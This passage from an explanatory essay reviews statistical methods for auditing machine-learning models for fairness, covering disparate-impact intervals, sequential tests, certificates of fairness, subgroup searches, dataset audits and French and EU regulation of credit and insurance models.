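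They get these bounds from the bootstrap. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replace it with a method that reweights the people in the sample until the data match a proposed set of disparities, then measures how much reweighting was needed. In simulations with two groups and 2,000 people, their 95% regions contained the true disparities in about 95% of runs, compared with 90% for the bootstrap.

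Tang and colleagues' "certificate of fairness" is much less convincing, because they issue it whenever the test fails to reject the hypothesis of no disparity at all. This reverses the burden of proof in the 2018 test, so a company can get the certificate more easily by providing less data.

In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) test whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance, rather than requiring exact equality. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk, they found that the reoffending rate was at least 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, at 90% confidence. This certifies a violation if the tolerance is one point, but not if it is three. It doesn't certify fairness at three points either, because a lower bound can't show that the gap is under three points. Since the verdict depends on the tolerance,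 the tolerance has to be set before anyone looks at the data.

All of these methods assume that the auditor already has her sample. An outside auditor may have to query a model one person at a time, and want to stop as soon as the result is clear. She can't rerun an ordinary 5% test after every query, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, instead track how much better the data fit a violation than compliance. They stop when the evidence for either one crosses a preset limit, so their procedure can also end with a finding of compliance.

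With a tolerance of five percentage points, the test found a violation in an Adult Income model after 191 queries on average, compared with 4,000 for the fixed-size test. All 20 runs reached the right answer. The comparison overstates the saving in queries because 4,000 was the query budget. The model's true gap was 17 points, and an ordinary test designed for a gap that size would need only a few hundred people, assuming acceptance rates of about 25% for men and 8% for women.

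Close cases remained difficult. When the same model's true positive rates differed by 7.5 points, 80% of the runs ended without a verdict. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also don't claim exact error rates for their stopping limits, which they borrowed from a simpler kind of sequential test. So a regulator couldn't yet use this procedure to promise that at most 5% of unfair models would pass.

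## From a statistical test to a certificate of fairness

Auditors need statistics because inspecting a model can miss unfairness. Two common checks are to confirm that the model never sees the protected attribute, and to change a person's sex or origin and see whether the decision changes. Besse and colleagues tried both on the Adult Income data in their 2020 survey, and neither revealed the models' very low DI.

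### Removing the protected attribute

The 2018 paper had already compared models with and without access to sex and origin:

| Model and index | With the attributes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, sex | 0.25 [0.21, 0.30] | 0.27 [0.23, 0.31] |
| Random forest, sex | 0.32 [0.27, 0.37] | 0.32 [0.28, 0.38] |
| Logit, origin | 0.51 [0.41, 0.60] | 0.56 [0.46, 0.66] |
| Random forest, origin | 0.58 [0.52, 0.61] | 0.58 [0.48, 0.68] |

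Even if the small improvements that Besse and colleagues dismissed as not significant were real, all four models would still fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin.

The survey repeated the experiment for sex with three kinds of model, and both DI and accuracy stayed almost the same. Training on equal numbers of men and women also made little difference. The likely reason is that other columns, such as occupation, weekly hours and marital status, carry much of the same information. The column that labels people "husband" or "wife" had already been deleted.

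The 2018 paper overreaches when it adds that women and non-white people can expect to earn less whatever their education. The DI compares all women with all men, so it can't show what happens to people with the same education.

The survey says the advice to drop the attribute comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. But Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) point out in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* that the GDPR treats sex as ordinary personal data. For insurers, the strict rule comes from the 2011 Test-Achats judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice prohibited pricing by gender. Chhun et al. read the judgment as restricting what goes into a pricing model, not as requiring equal prices on average, so an insurer can obey it and still charge men and women different average premiums.

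### Paired testing

In paired testing, an investigator submits two applications that differ only in the protected attribute and compares the decisions. According to the survey, French courts have accepted this as evidence since 2006, and it is effective at detecting discrimination by human recruiters.

A model that doesn't use sex as an input passes automatically. Suppose it accepts everyone who works more than 45 hours a week, which 30% of men and 10% of women do. Changing "female" to "male" on an application doesn't change the decision, yet the DI is 0.33.

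Besse and his co-authors also built models that do use sex but compute each decision twice, once as if the person were a man and once as if the person were a woman, and keep the better result. These models can't fail a paired test, but their DI hardly improved.

Their conclusion that removing the attribute and paired testing are both "irrelevant" to the fairness of machine learning is too strong. A model that fails a paired test treats people differently because of a protected attribute, which European law calls direct discrimination. But paired testing misses indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage.

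The survey suggests a better comparison, in which the other characteristics change along with sex. A woman's counterpart would be a man who works, say, longer hours, as men more often do. Someone has to decide which characteristics should change and by how much, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

### Certifying the data instead of the model

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2015) had used "certifying" in a different sense in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They asked whether anyone could predict the protected attribute from the rest of the data. If nobody can, no model that uses only those data can treat the two groups very differently.

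Suppose a model accepts a share a of group S=0 and a share b of group S=1, and we guess that everyone it accepts is in group S=1 and everyone it rejects is in group S=0. The guess is wrong for a share a of group S=0 and a share 1−b of group S=1, so the average error is (a + 1 − b)/2. If the DI is 0.8 or less, b is at least 1.25a, and the average error is at most 1/2 − a/8.

A model that accepts 40% of group S=0 and has a DI of 0.8 or less can therefore be used to guess the group with an average error of 45% or less. If every way of guessing the group from the data has an average error above 45%, no such model can exist.

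This kind of certificate covers every model that could be trained on the data, but it is hard to obtain. For models that accept 5% of group S=0, the best guess of group membership must have an error above 49.4%, so the data must reveal almost nothing about who belongs to which group. The auditor must also know the best possible guess, since a failure to predict sex may only mean that the prediction method was poor. The test by Besse and colleagues covers only one model, but that model can pass even if the data reveal everyone's sex.

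### What a certificate would say

ANITI, an AI institute in Toulouse, describes theoretical guarantees as an important requirement for certifying fair behaviour in its outline of Loubes's research chair. The 2018 test supplies one. An auditor who estimated a DI of 0.85 from 10,000 people could write:

> On 1 December 2026 we tested version 3 of the bank's lending model, with its cutoff at 0.5, on a random sample of 10,000 people who applied in France between January and June. We conclude that the approval rate for women is more than 0.8 times the rate for men. If this were false, the model would have had at most a 5% chance of passing our test.

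Each detail limits the claim. Applicants in another country may have different jobs and incomes, so the same model could have a different DI there. A new cutoff or a retrained model needs a new test. Even retraining on the same data can change the result, as Chhun and colleagues warn, because training involves random choices. The date matters because applicants change over time.

The error rate limits the chance that a bad model passes, but the share of certificates that are wrong can be much higher. Suppose a certifier tests 1,000 models at a 5% error rate, 900 with a true DI of exactly 0.8 and 100 with a true DI of 0.9, and the sample is large enough to give a model at 0.9 an 80% chance of passing. About 45 bad models and 80 good ones receive certificates, so 36% of the certificates are wrong. If half the models were good, about 6% would be wrong.

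Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. A firm whose model has a true DI of 0.8 has more than a 50% chance of passing at least once in 14 tries, each with a fresh sample. The certificate should therefore record how many times the firm has applied.

### Choosing what to certify

The certificate also has to be based on a specific index, and DI is a contested choice. Chhun and colleagues imagine two groups of 100 loan applicants each, where 80 people in group A and 50 in group B would repay. A bank that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people, and its DI would be 0.625. To approve 60 from each group, it would have to turn down 20 reliable borrowers in group A and lend to 10 people in group B who would default. If it instead made errors at the same rate in both groups, approving 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't, it would approve 74 people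 in group A and 50 in group B, for a DI of 0.68.

Equal approval rates therefore conflict with other reasonable standards whenever the groups repay at different rates. Chhun and colleagues consider this parity relevant only where risk is fairly similar across groups, which would rule it out for many loan models.

Besse and his co-authors ran into this conflict when they raised the DI on the Adult data to about 0.8 by giving women a lower cutoff than men. Overall accuracy fell only modestly, but the models wrongly predicted a high income for many more women.

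In the recorded incomes, about 11% of the women and 30% of the men earn more than $50,000. A model that predicts a high income for 30% of men must do so for 24% of women to reach a ratio of 0.8, and at least 55% of its high-income predictions for women will then be wrong. The authors concede that such errors could be very harmful to the decision-maker, and that separate cutoffs for men and women may be legally unfair.

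They also acknowledge that there is no consensus on the best definition of fairness. A certificate can use a different index, such as the ratio of true positive rates, for which they derived the same kind of interval.

No index can show whether a model was given the right goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, give the example of an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future costs. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Using a measure closer to medical need would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

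A DI of 1 would not be reassuring in such a case. If 20% of group S=0 and 10% of group S=1 need care, a programme that admits 10% of each group has a DI of 1 but leaves at least half of the sick people in group S=0 without help. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose the objective and who can contest the result.

### Who draws the sample

The 5% guarantee assumes a random sample. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025), Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, including Loubes, found that a fairness certificate can mislead when the audited firm chooses the sample. They advise auditors not to let the firm choose the sample freely, and to keep access to the full dataset or the right to request more data. They also recommend large samples, which they consider the most effective safeguard.

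### A good average in debt collection

Even a certificate issued honestly describes an average. *Audit de biais algorithmiques*, by Loubes, Rottembourg and Sourial, presents a case from the Regalia project based on 900,000 unpaid phone accounts sent to collection in France in early 2023. It compares six models that predict whether a customer will pay within 20 days. The best model had a DI for gender of 0.98 on 300,000 test cases, which would easily qualify it for a certificate.

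They then searched for groups of similar customers with a larger gap. In each of seven rounds, their program drew 1,000 such groups at random, computed the DI in each and kept the most unequal. In about ten seconds, it found groups, covering nearly 3% of customers, in which men were at a disadvantage. The DI in these groups fell as low as 0.4, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.65.

That interval is hard to trust, because a 95% interval is valid for a group chosen in advance, and this group was the worst of thousands. The interval is also so wide that, if it comes from the 2018 formula, either the men or the women in that zone received fewer than 20 favourable predictions.

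Loubes and colleagues warn that an auditor must rule out chance. An auditor can do this by searching for zones in half of the data and computing the interval on the other half. They also recommend comparing the model with the manual rules it replaces, since those may have been more biased.

### Auditing a set of faces

Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, audit training data instead of decisions. They ask whether a collection of face photos matches the world's population in age and skin type, and whether the women and men in it are similar in both respects.

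Labelling every photo by hand is expensive, so people label the skin type in only 100 to 1,000 of them. A neural network learns from those labels and predicts the rest, while an existing model estimates age and gender. Three statistical tests then compare the distributions. The dataset fails on a characteristic if at least two of the three tests reject equality.

The network correctly identified skin type in at best 76% of cases on one dataset and 65% on the other. To allow for its mistakes, the method randomly changes a matching share of the automatic labels, repeats this many times and takes the median result. The changes tend to make the groups look more alike. In the comparisons between women and men, they altered 88 of 126 results, and 84 of those became more favourable to the dataset.

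The method still found clear imbalances. In a sample of celebrity photos, 73% of the women but only 36% of the men were in their twenties. It also made mistakes on 10,000 computer-generated faces, where 11 of 70 comparisons showed a difference between women and men that the full set of hand labels did not support.

Lafargue and colleagues hope that companies will use their method when they have to certify training data under the EU's AI Act. The method is useful for finding problems, but passing the test is weak evidence of fairness, because the null hypothesis is equality and a less accurate network makes it easier to pass. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of women and men leans towards accepting equality. They would rather encourage companies to use the method than catch every problem.

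### The French supervisor's discussion paper

Chhun, Fliche and Uri wrote their paper for the ACPR, the French banking and insurance supervisor, which published it for consultation in July 2026. The paper is not an official ACPR position. Like Loubes, who was one of its reviewers, they object to point estimates reported on their own.

Chhun and colleagues list four sources of uncertainty: the sample, the randomness of training, the number of comparisons and the small size of some groups. They recommend that every fairness analysis include:

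- a confidence interval for each index, with the method used to compute it;
- the variation across several training runs, if the firm trains the model itself;
- for each group with no significant gap, the smallest gap that the data could have revealed.

The last item would prevent a common misreading of "no significant difference". With 500 women and 500 men, and an approval rate of 40% for men, an ordinary test of equality has at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the DI is about 0.79 or lower. A bank that reports no significant difference from such a sample may still be close to failing the four-fifths rule.

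Chhun and colleagues depart from the 2018 test's use of 0.8 as a threshold. They find no scientific basis for a universal threshold and regard 0.8 as a pragmatic warning level. A threshold of 0.8 works badly where nearly everyone gets a loan. If a lender approves 95% of men and 76% of women, the DI is 0.8, even though it refuses women almost five times as often. Chhun and colleagues recommend judging the size of a gap, its statistical robustness and its practical effects in context. A certificate can accommodate this if someone sets the threshold before the test.

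Many firms lack the data for such a test. In workshops with the ACPR in 2025, banks and insurers reported that for most purposes they collect only gender, age and place of residence. A bank that doesn't record origin can't compute a DI by origin. Chhun and colleagues note that the AI Act allows firms to process sensitive data to detect bias, but only under strict conditions.

### What European law requires

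The AI Act treats credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses. Article 10 requires examining the training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and taking measures to prevent and reduce them. It sets no numerical threshold. Although the article refers to data, Chhun and colleagues argue that the duty must in practice extend to a system's outputs. European standards bodies are working out the details, but they are behind schedule.

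Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amending regulation postponed firms' duties under the Act for these uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

Even then, comparing the DI with 0.8 would prove neither compliance nor a violation. Chhun and colleagues find no requirement in French or EU law for equal approval rates in finance. They define a disparity as any systematic difference between groups, and discrimination as a difference that is unacceptable in its context under the law or the firm's own policy.

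In car insurance, whether a pricing rule that affects men and women differently is allowed depends on its justification. According to European Commission guidelines they cite, an insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, although men drive more powerful cars on average, because engine size is directly related to risk. It may not charge tall drivers more, because height has no such connection. Both rules could produce the same gap between men and women, with the same confidence interval.
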